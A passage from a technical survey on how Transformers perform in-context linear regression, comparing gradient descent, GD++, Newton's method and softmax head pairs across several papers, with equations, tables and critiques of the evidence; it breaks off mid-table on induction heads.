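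The right answer stays the same because the layer transforms the query in the same way as the examples. The exception is an eigenvalue of exactly $1/\gamma$, which the layer changes to zero. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the layer would erase the first direction from the example above, and later layers could extract no more information about it.

The best $\gamma$ also changes from layer to layer. Repeating the transformation with $\gamma = 0.2$ lowers the condition number only from 1.8 to 1.5, because the eigenvalues are now smaller. Using $\gamma = 0.5$ instead lowers it to about 1.1. A looped network can't make this adjustment because it uses the same weights in every layer. Von Oswald and colleagues say this is why a five-layer network with separate weights outperformed a looped one that applied its layer ten times.

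### How closely trained networks match GD++

The evidence is strongest for looped networks. After von Oswald and colleagues tuned $\eta$ and $\gamma$, GD++ matched the two-pass network's predictions and loss, both on inputs like those in training and on shifted ones. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also worked, after the same scaling correction as for one layer. In a network that looped three times, the new block was visible in the trained output-value product, with equal entries along the block's diagonal.

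The trained value of $\gamma$ fell from 0.179 in networks trained with 10 examples per prompt to 0.029 with 100 examples, which makes sense because extra examples make the eigenvalues of $S$ larger. With 25 examples, the trained value was 0.099. Condition numbers clustered near 1 at this value and grew very rapidly above 0.1.

For the five-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues had to tune a separate $\eta$ and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all. GD++ then matched the network's predictions almost perfectly, and both had a loss close to zero. Summarising the network's behaviour with ten numbers is a strong result, because its key-query and output-value products contained 1,210 entries in total (each token held ten inputs and one label).

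However, averaging the weights worked for only some random seeds, which von Oswald and colleagues attribute to the scales of different layers affecting one another. The five-layer network may use GD++ in an equivalent form that nobody has aligned with the construction, or it may use something else that gives nearly the same predictions. The match also worsened on inputs far from the training range, and even there it may look better than it should. In networks deeper than two layers, the experimenters clipped all token values to between −10 and 10 for both the network and the algorithm, which limits how much the two can differ.

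A larger network with 12 layers, MLPs and four linear heads per layer also stayed close to GD++.

### Which optima the theorems cover

Ahn and colleagues asked whether such weights are the best available. They studied layers of the form

$$P_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} B_\ell & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q_\ell = -\begin{pmatrix} A_\ell & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $P_\ell$ is the output-value product and $Q_\ell$ the key-query product. Setting $B_\ell = 0$ keeps the inputs fixed, so that Lemma 1 applies. Allowing other values of $B_\ell$ lets the layers rewrite the inputs, as in GD++.

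| Result | Layers | Restriction | Distribution of inputs; of $w$ | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | any number | $B_\ell = 0$ | any | each layer takes one preconditioned gradient step |
| Theorem 2 | two | $B_\ell = 0$, $A_\ell$ symmetric | $N(0, I)$; $N(0, I)$ | some global optimum has diagonal $A_\ell$ |
| Theorem 3 | any number | $B_\ell = 0$ | $N(0,\Sigma)$; $N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$ | critical points with $A_\ell = a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$ |
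| Theorem 4 | any number | block form above | $N(0,\Sigma)$; $N(0,\Sigma^{-1})$ | critical points with $A_\ell = a_\ell\Sigma^{-1}$, $B_\ell = b_\ell I$ |

Only Theorem 2 concerns a global optimum, and only among weights that satisfy its restrictions. A diagonal $A_\ell$ gives each coordinate its own step size. The data distribution is symmetric across coordinates, so one would expect equal step sizes, but the theorem doesn't prove this. It also doesn't show whether an unrestricted two-layer network could do better, though the success of GD++ suggests that it could.

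Theorems 3 and 4 are weaker. Ahn and colleagues prove that the stated family of weights contains points where the gradient of the loss is as small as we like. This doesn't guarantee that the family contains a point where the gradient is exactly zero, and such a point wouldn't have to be a minimum. The paper also proves that the loss can have several critical points.

Assuming that $w$ has covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the problem to one with equal variances, as in the result by Mahankali and colleagues. The weights in Theorem 4 carry out GD++ on this rescaled problem, and when $\Sigma = I$ they implement GD++ exactly, up to step sizes.

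### The three-layer experiments

Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks on five-dimensional inputs to see what training produces in practice. The input variances along the principal directions were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. They ran each experiment five times, with a new random rotation of these directions each time.

In the first experiment, each prompt had 20 examples and $B_\ell$ was fixed at zero. The loss fell almost to zero. To find out which algorithm the network had learned, Ahn and colleagues measured how far a matrix $M$ is from any multiple of the identity:

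$$\mathrm{Dist}(M, I) = \min_\alpha \frac{\lVert M - \alpha I\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert}.$$

For plain gradient descent, $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity and $\mathrm{Dist}(A_\ell, I)$ is zero. For the preconditioned version in Theorem 3, $\mathrm{Dist}(\Sigma^{1/2}A_\ell\Sigma^{1/2}, I)$ is zero instead. With the variances used in the experiment, exact preconditioned descent would score 0.78 on the first measure and 0 on the second, while plain descent would score 0 and 0.53. During training the second measure fell towards zero and the first stayed roughly constant, so the network had learned to precondition. Both measures ignore the overall size of the matrix, so they don't check the step sizes.

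The second experiment also trained $B_0$ and $B_1$, using 10 examples per prompt. $B_2$ has no effect because no later layer uses the inputs it changes. Both matrices approached multiples of the identity, the $A_\ell$ again approached multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$, and the loss again approached zero. The $A_\ell$ also grew from the first layer to the last. GD++ would need this growth because each transformation shrinks the inputs and leaves them better conditioned, so later steps can be larger.

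These experiments are weaker evidence about roles than their agreement with the theorems might suggest. Without restrictions, the two products in three layers would have 216 entries. The first experiment trained 75 of them and the second 125. The experimenters held the rest at the values in the construction, so every head had to compare inputs with inputs, and labels could never affect the inputs or the scores. Training found the right matrices for roles that people had already assigned. The looped networks of von Oswald and colleagues are better evidence that training can find the roles themselves, because nothing forced their weights into this form.

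### Newton's method as a rival

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that trained Transformers resemble a different algorithm. *Iterative Newton* builds up an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$ and uses it to solve for the weights:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

With a single input dimension, $S = 2$ and $M_0 = 0.3$, the relative error $1 - M_kS$ starts at 0.4. Each iteration squares it, giving 0.16, 0.026 and 0.0007. Gradient descent with step size 0.3 also has an error of 0.4 after its first step, but each further step only multiplies the error by 0.4, so it takes three more steps to reach 0.026. In general, reaching an error $\epsilon$ on a problem with condition number $\kappa$ takes on the order of $\kappa\log(1/\epsilon)$ gradient steps, but only $\log\kappa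 + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ Newton iterations. Methods like Newton's are called *second-order* because they use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of 12-layer softmax network as Garg and colleagues, on the same regression tasks. They froze it and trained a new linear readout on each layer, which gave them a prediction from every depth. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations or gradient descent steps that produced the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each extra layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. In later layers, the best-matching runs of the two algorithms were about equally similar to the network, so the evidence against gradient descent is the number of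 steps it needs.

They repeated the test on inputs with a condition number of 100 and principal directions that changed at random with every prompt. The network still matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This test also rules out a fixed preconditioner of the kind in Theorem 3.

It does not rule out GD++, which calculates its transformation from the inputs in each prompt. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that GD++ with well-chosen parameters needs on the order of $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, the same rate as Newton's method. The eigenvalue formula explains this speed. Suppose earlier layers have brought all eigenvalues to between 0.9 and 1.1. With $\gamma = 1/3$, the function $s(1-\gamma s)^2$ peaks at $s = 1$ and is almost flat nearby, so the new eigenvalues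 all lie between 0.441 and 0.444, and the condition number falls from 1.22 to 1.008. Each layer roughly squares the relative spread of the eigenvalues, just as each Newton iteration squares its error.

Fu and colleagues welcome this result as support for their conclusion, which is only that Transformers approximate *some* second-order method. BFGS, a related algorithm, fits their layer-by-layer data in a similar way. Much of the apparent conflict is therefore about what "gradient descent" means. One literature uses the term to include GD++, while the other uses it for the plain version, which von Oswald and colleagues had already found inadequate.

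### Telling GD++ and Newton's method apart

The two can be told apart by the intermediate results, but not by the convergence rate. Fu and colleagues also give a construction for Newton's method. It uses three layers to set up $M_0$, one layer per iteration and five layers to turn the result into a prediction, so $k$ iterations take $k + 8$ layers. An earlier construction for looped Transformers needed 13 layers per iteration. During the iterations, each input token holds $M_k S x_j$ or a similar product next to the original $x_j$, and the labels stay unchanged in their own tokens until the end.

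This construction is a poor hypothesis about the trained network. With 12 layers, it can run only four iterations, while the trained network matches the performance of 21. The construction also conflicts with the readout experiment. Its query token contains no information about the labels until they enter the computation, so no linear readout could extract a prediction from the middle layers. In the trained network, such readouts work and improve with depth. GD++ fits this finding much better because it keeps a running prediction in the query token at every layer. Some other way of arranging Newton's method might fit it too.

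Stopping all tokens from attending to the labels in the early layers could test this further. The Newton construction would still give the same answer, but a network running GD++ would lose its first few steps.

In linear attention, finding a running prediction would be much weaker evidence of a particular algorithm. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that after any number of such layers, the query's label slot holds $-w\cdot x_{\text{query}}$ for some vector $w$ that depends on the examples. This is true for any weights, including random ones. Researchers therefore have to show that $w$ changes from layer to layer as it would under that algorithm.

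Very small problems may not need an iterative method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a construction that uses layer normalisation to fit a line to one-dimensional data in closed form. In some networks trained with a penalty on large weights, this mechanism accounted for most of the fit, although a second, unidentified mechanism improved it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that the output of a trained linear attention network splits into one part that captures the slope of the least-squares line and another that corrects its constant term.

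### Prompts with different amounts of noise

Doubling every label in the prompt doubles the prediction of every algorithm so far, including gradient descent, GD++, Newton's method and least squares. This property is easy to test, but it becomes a weakness when some prompts are noisier than others.

With noisy labels, the best estimate is smaller than the least-squares estimate. For $n$ examples with equal-variance inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is the least-squares estimate multiplied by roughly $n/(n+\sigma^2)$. With 20 examples, this factor is 0.95 for $\sigma = 1$ and 0.69 for $\sigma = 3$. A network given prompts at both noise levels has to estimate the noise from the labels and shrink its answer accordingly.

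Vladymyrov and colleagues trained single-head linear networks of one to seven layers on such mixtures, using 20 examples in 10 dimensions. They compared unrestricted weights with diagonal ones. A diagonal layer has four adjustable numbers:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \omega_{xx} S x_i + \omega_{xy}\,y_i\sum_j y_jx_j, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i + \omega_{yx}\sum_j y_j\,x_j\cdot x_i + \omega_{yy}\,y_i\sum_j y_j^2.$$

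GD++ uses only $\omega_{xx}$, which conditions the inputs, and $\omega_{yx}$, which takes the gradient step. The other two make the network sensitive to noise. A negative $\omega_{yy}$ shrinks the labels more when they are large. The effect of $\omega_{xy}$ takes two layers to appear. If the first layer uses only this term and the second takes a gradient step, the step size is approximately

$$-\omega_{yx}\Big(1 + \omega_{xy}\sum_j r_j^2\Big),$$

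where $r_j$ is the error that least squares leaves on example $j$. With both numbers negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps. This resembles the common practice of stopping gradient descent early when data are noisy.

When the noise level varied continuously, networks limited to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed guess at it. With five or more layers, the diagonal and unrestricted networks matched or beat ridge regression with a tuned estimate of the noise for each prompt. A version of that estimator built on gradient descent needed about 100 steps.

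Plotting the error separately for each noise level shows which algorithm a network uses. GD++ does well only around one noise level, while the more flexible networks do well across the whole range once they have three or more layers. When the networks were trained only on noise levels 1 and 3, the unrestricted network had lower error at those levels, but the diagonal one had lower error at levels not used in training.

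The block form in Ahn and colleagues' experiments sets $\omega_{xy}$ and $\omega_{yy}$ to zero, so it can express only algorithms whose predictions double when the labels do. This restriction does no harm on noise-free tasks. The unrestricted networks that Vladymyrov and colleagues inspected also ended up with mostly diagonal weights, plus a possible low-rank component, which suggests that training naturally separates input and label slots. But what the weights do within that layout depends on the training tasks, and GD++ is the version suited to tasks with one fixed noise level.

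### Prompts from outside the training subspace

In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reject all of these accounts. They trained a GPT-2-style Transformer on 20-dimensional inputs that always lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the other 10 dimensions and from the full space. Least squares works equally well on any subspace, but the Transformer failed outside the subspace it was trained on. Restricting the task vectors $w$ instead of the inputs gave very similar results. The researchers conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how these networks generalise.

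Garg and colleagues had trained their network on all 20 dimensions, so their test on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace contained no unfamiliar directions. The network's low error on that test, 0.0014 after 20 examples, therefore only appears to contradict the result above.

The failure is good evidence that the network has not learned a general-purpose least-squares routine. It is much weaker evidence against gradient steps, because a layer that performs an exact gradient step on every training prompt would fail in the same way. If every training input to a single linear layer with preconditioner $A$ lies in a subspace, the entries of $A$ that act on the other directions never affect the output during training. Their gradient is zero, so they keep their initial values, which are usually tiny. The trained layer still performs preconditioned gradient descent, but its preconditioner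 ignores those directions, so it predicts almost zero for a prompt from the other 10 dimensions.

For restricted task vectors, we should expect a good learner to fail this way. If $w$ always lies in a known 10-dimensional subspace, a learner that uses this fact needs only 10 noise-free examples, while least squares needs 20. The same assumption makes the learner's predictions wrong when $w$ lies elsewhere.

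A fairer comparison would run each candidate algorithm on inputs projected onto the training subspace and check whether its errors match the network's. On prompts from the other 10 dimensions, the projected algorithms all predict zero. If the network's error on those prompts were well above the error from predicting zero, none of these algorithms could explain it.

Hill and colleagues also found that the network's residual stream tended to have the same two leading directions of variation for familiar prompts, while the directions for unfamiliar prompts were unstable. A score of this pattern's strength correlated closely with low loss. The score can indicate that a prompt is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network runs on familiar ones.

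Their other objection is that, even on familiar prompts, the network's error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares, which is harder to answer with a projection. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found a similar limit in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, where the squared error stopped falling at about $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent. They also found that Transformers struggle to learn precise element-wise multiplication, which every algorithm in this section requires. Twenty-one exact Newton iterations on a well-conditioned problem would leave almost no error, so the trained network follows a second-order method only down to a certain accuracy. Fu and colleagues suggest that training does little to make the last layers reduce the error further because it is already so small.

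## Softmax attention and its positive and negative heads

The constructions for gradient descent and GD++ need attention weights that can be negative and add up to any total. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one, so restoring the softmax breaks the one-head construction. Trained softmax layers still come very close to a gradient step, but they do so using heads of opposite sign.

### Why one softmax head falls short

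Suppose a softmax head keeps the two products of the linear construction. Its key-query product is $\omega$ times the identity on the inputs, and its output-value product reads the label with strength $\mu$. With $n$ examples, it predicts

$$\hat y = \mu\sum_{i=1}^n p_i\,y_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\omega\,x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}})}{\sum_m \exp(\omega\,x_m\cdot x_{\text{query}})}.$$

This is a weighted average of the labels, multiplied by $\mu$. Statisticians call the method kernel regression.

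The prediction from one gradient step starting at zero changes sign when the query does, but a weighted average of the labels may not. Take the examples $(2, 4)$ and $(-1, -2)$, which fit $y = 2x$, and let $\omega = 0.1$. For the query 1, the weights are 0.574 and 0.426 and the average label is 1.447. For the query $-1$, the weights swap and the average is 0.553. Both averages are positive, but the right answers are 2 and $-2$, so no choice of $\mu$ can fix both. The averages are $1 + 0.447$ and $1 - 0.447$, where 1 is the plain mean of the labels and only the second term depends on the query.

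Raising $\omega$ to 1 gives averages of 3.72 and $-1.72$, which at least have the right signs. But the head puts 95 per cent of its weight on a single example, which wastes information when there are many noisy examples.

### The weights that training finds

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single softmax layers with different numbers of heads. Each prompt had 40 examples in 5 dimensions, with label noise of variance 0.1. Training started from ordinary random weights, whereas in the convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues the two products have the right form from the start.

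Every head ended up with the products described above, so two numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$, describe each head.

| Heads in the layer | Trained $\omega$ | Trained $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 |
| Four | 0.13 in one head, −0.13 in two, about 0 in one | 3.5 in the first, −3.5 shared by the next two, about 0 in the last |

He and colleagues call a head positive or negative according to the sign of $\omega$, which always matched the sign of $\mu$. A positive head gives more weight to examples that point the same way as the query and adds their labels, while a negative head gives more weight to examples that point the opposite way and subtracts their labels. With two or more heads, the active ones had nearly equal $|\omega|$, and their $\mu$ values added up to about zero.

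The fourth head in the last row contributes nothing. Such dummy heads appeared in some runs with three or four heads, depending on the random seed. Neither adding a dummy head nor splitting the negative role between two heads changes the prediction. The layers with two, three and four heads all computed nearly the same function, so their weights are close to equivalent.

### Subtracting the negative head from the positive one

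Write $s_i = x_i\cdot x_{\text{query}}$ and let $\bar s$, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the means over the examples. Let the positive head have $\omega = \gamma$ and the negative head $\omega = -\gamma$. If the scores $\gamma s_i$ are small, then $\exp(\gamma s_i) \approx 1 + \gamma s_i$, and dividing by the total gives

$$p_i \approx \frac{1 + \gamma s_i}{n(1 + \gamma\bar s)} \approx \frac1n\bigl(1 + \gamma(s_i - \bar s)\bigr).$$

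The positive head's average is therefore $\bar y + \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_i y_i(s_i - \bar s)$. The negative head has the same expression with $-\gamma$. Multiplying the averages by $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and adding them cancels $\bar y$, leaving

$$\hat y \approx \frac{2\mu\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_{\text{query}}.$$

This is one gradient step from zero with learning rate $2\mu\gamma$, except that the inputs are centred. In the two-example prompt, the heads' averages differ by $1.447 - 0.553 = 0.893$, and the formula without $\mu$ gives 0.9. The approximation is close because the second-order terms are the same in both heads, so they cancel too.

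The centring comes from the softmax. Adding the same vector to every example input, but not to the query, changes all the scores by the same amount and so leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The same shift would change a plain gradient step. Centring the inputs also makes the mean label irrelevant, because the deviations $x_i - \bar x$ sum to zero. The pair of heads therefore computes the sample covariance between inputs and labels.

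The trained numbers fit this account closely. The two-head layer has an effective learning rate of 0.887, and the best rate for a centred step on this task is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (1+\sigma^2)\,d/n} = 0.879.$$

The layer's error also matched gradient descent's over a range of prompt lengths. The error curves can't show whether the step is centred, because the centred and plain versions performed almost identically. With 40 examples in 5 dimensions, Gaussian inputs and no noise, centring raises the error by only about 2 per cent.

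Von Oswald and colleagues had already proposed the subtraction in an appendix, but they absorbed the softmax denominator into the other weights and so missed the centring. In their experiments, one softmax head could not match a gradient step even after tuning. Adding a second head greatly reduced the gap but did not close it. The trained key-query products of the two heads had unwanted off-diagonal entries that cancelled when added. Their prompts had 10 examples in 10 dimensions. At that size, centring would worsen the result by about 5 per cent for Gaussian inputs, so it may explain part of the remaining gap.

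### What the second head buys

One head isn't hopeless. For Gaussian inputs and a very long prompt, the weighted average approaches $\omega\,w\cdot x_{\text{query}}$, which is the right answer up to scale. The trouble comes from the random variation in shorter prompts. He and colleagues approximate the expected loss for long prompts by

$$\sigma^2 + \Bigl(1 - \sum_h\mu_h\omega_h\Bigr)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{h,h'}\mu_h\mu_{h'}\exp(d\,\omega_h\omega_{h'}).$$

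The squared term measures how far the prediction is from the right scale, and the last term measures random variation. For a single head, the last sum is $\mu^2\exp(d\omega^2)$. If $\omega$ is small, $\mu$ must be large to reach the right scale, which magnifies chance fluctuations in the mean label, while a large $\omega$ concentrates the weights on a few examples. The best compromise is $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, or 0.45 in five dimensions, with $\mu = 1.63$. The trained values are reasonably close, at $\omega = 0.52$ and $\mu = 1.42$.

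Two opposite heads avoid the compromise because the mean label cancels. They can use a small $\omega$, which spreads the attention weights almost evenly over all the examples, and compensate with a large $\mu$. According to the formula, their error, excluding label noise, is about 12 per cent of the error from always predicting zero, compared with 27 per cent for one head.

The approximate loss keeps falling as $\gamma$ goes to zero and $\mu$ goes to infinity, so no finite weights attain the optimum. The linear construction's weights, by contrast, carry out the step exactly. In practice the loss is so flat that training stops early. At the trained $\gamma$ of 0.127, the formula gives $\mu = 3.47$, and the trained value is 3.50.

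The theory also explains part of how the pattern arises. If the $\mu$ values don't add up to zero, the layer adds a multiple of the mean label to every answer, and the gradient shifts all the $\mu$ values by the same amount until their sum is zero. Meanwhile, $\omega$ and $\mu$ in each head pull each other towards the same sign. But this analysis assumes that every head already compares inputs and reads only labels. The evidence that training produces those two roles from random weights is experimental. The optimality theorem also applies only to the approximate loss and to heads with equal $|\omega|$.

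### Longer prompts

He and colleagues trained attention layers on 40-example prompts and tested them on prompts of 10 to 100 examples. The softmax layers' error kept falling as prompts grew, while a linear attention layer's error began to rise beyond 40 examples. The linear layer had the factor $1/40$ built into its weights, so its step with 80 examples was about twice as large as with 40. Softmax divides by its own total, so it adjusts automatically to the number of examples.

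This advantage comes from normalising rather than from the exponential, because the linear layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed, which divides by the actual number of examples, also improves on longer prompts. The softmax layer shares a limitation with that linear layer, because $2\mu\gamma$ stays fixed. With unlimited examples, the two-head layer's predictions would still be 11 per cent too small, and its error would be about 1 per cent of the error from predicting zero. The single head's error would be about 7 per cent.

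### Which property of softmax calls for two heads

Softmax makes the weights positive and fixes their total, and experiments with other functions help to separate the effects of these two restrictions. He and colleagues replaced $\exp(x)$ in two-head layers with $1 + Cx$, $(1+Cx)^2$ and $1 + \tanh(x)$, still dividing by the total. With each function, the layers developed a positive and a negative head. Since $1 + Cx$ allows negative weights, the fixed total is enough to make an opposite pair useful. The effective learning rates for $1 + Cx$ were between 0.879 and 0.881, almost exactly the best rate for a centred step. The other two functions gave rates slightly above 1.

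Ahn and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the weights cannot be negative but can have any total. Their Theorem 5 concerns a single head that applies ReLU to each score and doesn't normalise. For Gaussian inputs with equal variances, and assuming that the example labels cannot affect the scores, one set of optimal weights has the same form as for linear attention. The key-query product is a multiple of the identity, with size

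$$\frac{1}{\frac12\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{d+2}{n}}.$$

Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \frac12(s + |s|)$, a ReLU head's output is half a gradient step plus a term built from $|s|$, which doesn't change sign when the query does. That term averages to zero over prompts but acts as noise within each one. The head's expected error, as a fraction of the error from predicting zero, is $(2d+3)/(n+2d+3)$. With 20 examples in 5 dimensions, this is 39 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for linear attention. The ReLU head does worse because it ignores every example on one side of the query, so it performs as if it had about half the data.

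Two opposite ReLU heads would remove the noise completely, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = s$. Each restriction alone is therefore a reason to use a pair of heads. The theorem also gives a reason for caution when comparing weights, since a linear head and a ReLU head can have the same products up to scale and still compute different functions.

### Correlated inputs

He and colleagues also trained a two-head softmax layer on inputs with correlation $0.5^{|i-j|}$ between coordinates $i$ and $j$. The output-value products kept their form, but the key-query products changed from $\pm\gamma I$ to $\pm\gamma\,\Omega$, where the matrix $\Omega$ acts as a preconditioner.

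The choice of correlations allows a fairly precise check of $\Omega$. The exact inverse of this covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is zero everywhere except on the diagonal and right next to it. The best preconditioner for a finite prompt is instead the inverse of

$$\Bigl(1+\frac1n\Bigr)\Sigma + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + d\sigma^2}{n}\,I,$$

which extends the formula of Ahn and colleagues to noisy labels. This inverse has small entries two places off the diagonal, and so did the trained matrices. The softmax heads seem to have learned the same adjustment for limited data as a linear layer would. The evidence is a visual comparison of heatmaps, and He and colleagues present the match as a conjecture.

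### One head serving two tasks

A head is not always positive or negative as a whole. In another experiment, each example had six inputs and two labels. The first label depended on inputs 1 to 4 and the second on inputs 3 to 6.

A single head acted as a kernel regressor for both tasks, with somewhat larger key-query entries for the two shared inputs. Two heads formed an opposite pair that also served both tasks. With four heads, each task had its own pair, which used only the inputs relevant to that task.

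With three heads, the layer still performed a separate centred step for each task, but all three heads contributed to both steps. The third was a negative head for the first task and a positive head for the second. He and colleagues call this superposition. The details varied between runs.

A small set of numbers shows how three heads can be enough:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
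| Output strength for task 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Output strength for task 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Key-query entry for inputs 1–2 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Key-query entry for inputs 3–4 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Key-query entry for inputs 5–6 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Each task's output strengths add up to zero, so the mean labels cancel. Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives how strongly a task uses an input. Task 1 gets 1 for inputs 1 to 4 and 0 for inputs 5 and 6, and task 2 gets the reverse pattern. A real layer would use much smaller key-query entries and correspondingly larger output strengths. The third head has the same signs as the one in the trained layer.

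With only two heads, the strengths for each task must be a number and its negative, so both tasks must use the inputs in the same proportions. In the small-score regime, $N$ tasks that need different steps require at least $N + 1$ heads, rather than $2N$. A researcher looking for one pair of heads per task would not find them in the three-head layer, although it does the same job.

### Multiple heads in sparse regression

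The number of useful heads also varies by layer in a deeper network. In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) trained multi-layer Transformers on regression problems where at most 4 of 16 inputs affected the label. They removed one head at a time and measured how much the error rose. All the heads in the first layer mattered to a similar degree, but in each later layer one head mattered much more than the rest.

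They then kept every head in the first layer and only the most important one in each later layer. After further training, this network performed almost as well as the original at every depth, and better than a network with one head in every layer.

Their proposed explanation is a construction in linear attention. The first layer has one head per input dimension, and head $j$ computes

$$\hat r_j = \frac1n\sum_i x_{ij}\,y_i$$

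and multiplies input $j$ by it, in the query as well as in the examples. Inputs unrelated to the label shrink towards zero. The later layers, with one head each, perform gradient descent on the rescaled inputs.

One gradient step from zero would produce the weights $\hat r_j$, up to the learning rate. For unrelated inputs with equal variances, the next step gives weights on the original inputs that are roughly proportional to $\hat r_j^3$. If one input has $\hat r = 0.5$ and another has 0.1 by chance, the ratio of their weights grows from 5 to about 125. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and few relevant inputs, this method has lower error than ridge regression or ordinary gradient descent.

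The evidence that trained networks do this is indirect. The researchers extracted the first layer's output for a set of unlabelled inputs and ran gradient descent on it with the true labels. Gradient descent reached lower error when the first layer had four or eight heads than when it had one. This shows that extra heads produce a more useful representation, but other kinds of preprocessing could also produce one. A direct test would check whether the representation of input $j$ scales with $\hat r_j$.

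The heads in the later layers don't seem to form opposite pairs like those in one-layer softmax networks. Removing either head of a balanced pair would do serious damage, so the removal test should have found two important heads if there were one. Deeper networks may not need pairs, because other layers can remove a constant term.

### Whether the linear construction survives

Much of the linear construction carries over to one softmax layer. As predicted, each active head compares inputs with inputs and reads only labels, and the whole layer takes a step very close to the predicted one. He et al. also show that $2H$ softmax heads can approximate any layer of $H$ linear heads if the token vectors average to about zero, so the earlier constructions have softmax versions too.

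Neither head performs the gradient step alone. In the trained pair, one head outputs half the step plus 3.5 times the mean label, and the other outputs half the step minus the same amount. On typical prompts the mean-label part is larger, so someone who compared each head's output with a gradient step would find a poor match and might wrongly conclude that the layer does something else. Removing one head would also be misleading. Under the approximate loss, the error would rise from about 12 to 67 per cent of the error from predicting zero, and more than half of the new error would come from the mean label that the removed head had cancelled.

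A better test of the pair is to add a constant $b$ to every label in the prompt. The positive head's output should rise by $3.5b$ and the negative head's should fall by the same amount, leaving the prediction unchanged.

The softmax results therefore keep the construction but revise it so that a group of heads takes the gradient step together, with only the group's total fixed. They don't settle whether "gradient descent" is the best name for what the group does. "Covariance estimate" fits equally well, as it does for a single linear layer, and is literally correct after centring. Only deeper networks could separate the two descriptions, and He and colleagues leave those to future work.

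## Attention heads that pair each input with its label

The gradient-step constructions put each input and its label into one token, but in text the label would come at least one token later. An attention head takes each value from the same position as its key, so a head that matches an input would miss the label that follows. The network therefore needs an earlier layer to combine each input with its label. Von Oswald and colleagues give weights for such a layer, which closely resembles half of a circuit that researchers had already found in language models.

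### Copying the neighbouring token

In their Proposition 3, the prompt alternates between inputs and labels. Each token has a slot for its content and an equally large slot for a unit vector $p_j$ that marks its position. Let $S$ be the matrix that shifts positions by one, so that $S p_j = p_{j+1}$. The construction is

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & S\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ I & -S^\top\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = I.$$

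(The published value matrix uses $S$ where it needs the reverse shift $S^\top$.)

The query at position $j$ is $p_{j+1}$ and the key at position $i$ is $p_i$, so the score is 1 for the next token and 0 for every other token. The next token's value is its content minus $p_j$. Adding this value to token $j$ replaces $p_j$ with the next token's content. Each input token then holds both $x$ and $y$, and the next layer can take the gradient step.

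The proposition also covers softmax attention, but only if the scores are further apart. A prompt with ten examples and a query has 21 tokens. With scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives the right neighbour 12 per cent of the weight. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises this to 99.9 per cent.

Label tokens also copy their neighbours, so $y_1$ ends up in the same token as $x_2$, an unrelated input. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest an extra pair of heads to blank out these tokens.

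### Two layers that take one step

The construction uses one layer to pair inputs with labels, so a two-layer network should be able to perform only one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only networks on alternating input and label tokens, and the loss settled at the level of one step, as predicted. Training took about ten times as long as it did when each token contained both an input and its label, and its speed varied a lot between random seeds.

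The researchers also measured how strongly the first layer's output at each token depended on every token in the prompt. Shortly before the loss dropped, the output began to depend on the next token, while the other tokens still had almost no effect.

This order makes sense because the second layer cannot learn the gradient step until it has input-label pairs. But the evidence for the copying role is correlational. A causal test would swap the copied labels of two examples after the first layer and check whether the prediction changes as it would if the labels were swapped in the prompt.

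Linear attention in the first layer is another case where suitable weights exist, as Proposition 3 shows, but training failed, at least with the methods in these experiments. Softmax attention seems to learn copying much more easily. Von Oswald and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

### The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues had earlier described a two-layer circuit in small attention-only language models that also begins by copying a neighbour. First, a *previous-token head* adds to each position a copy of the token before it. An *induction head* then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

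Take the sequence A B C A:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
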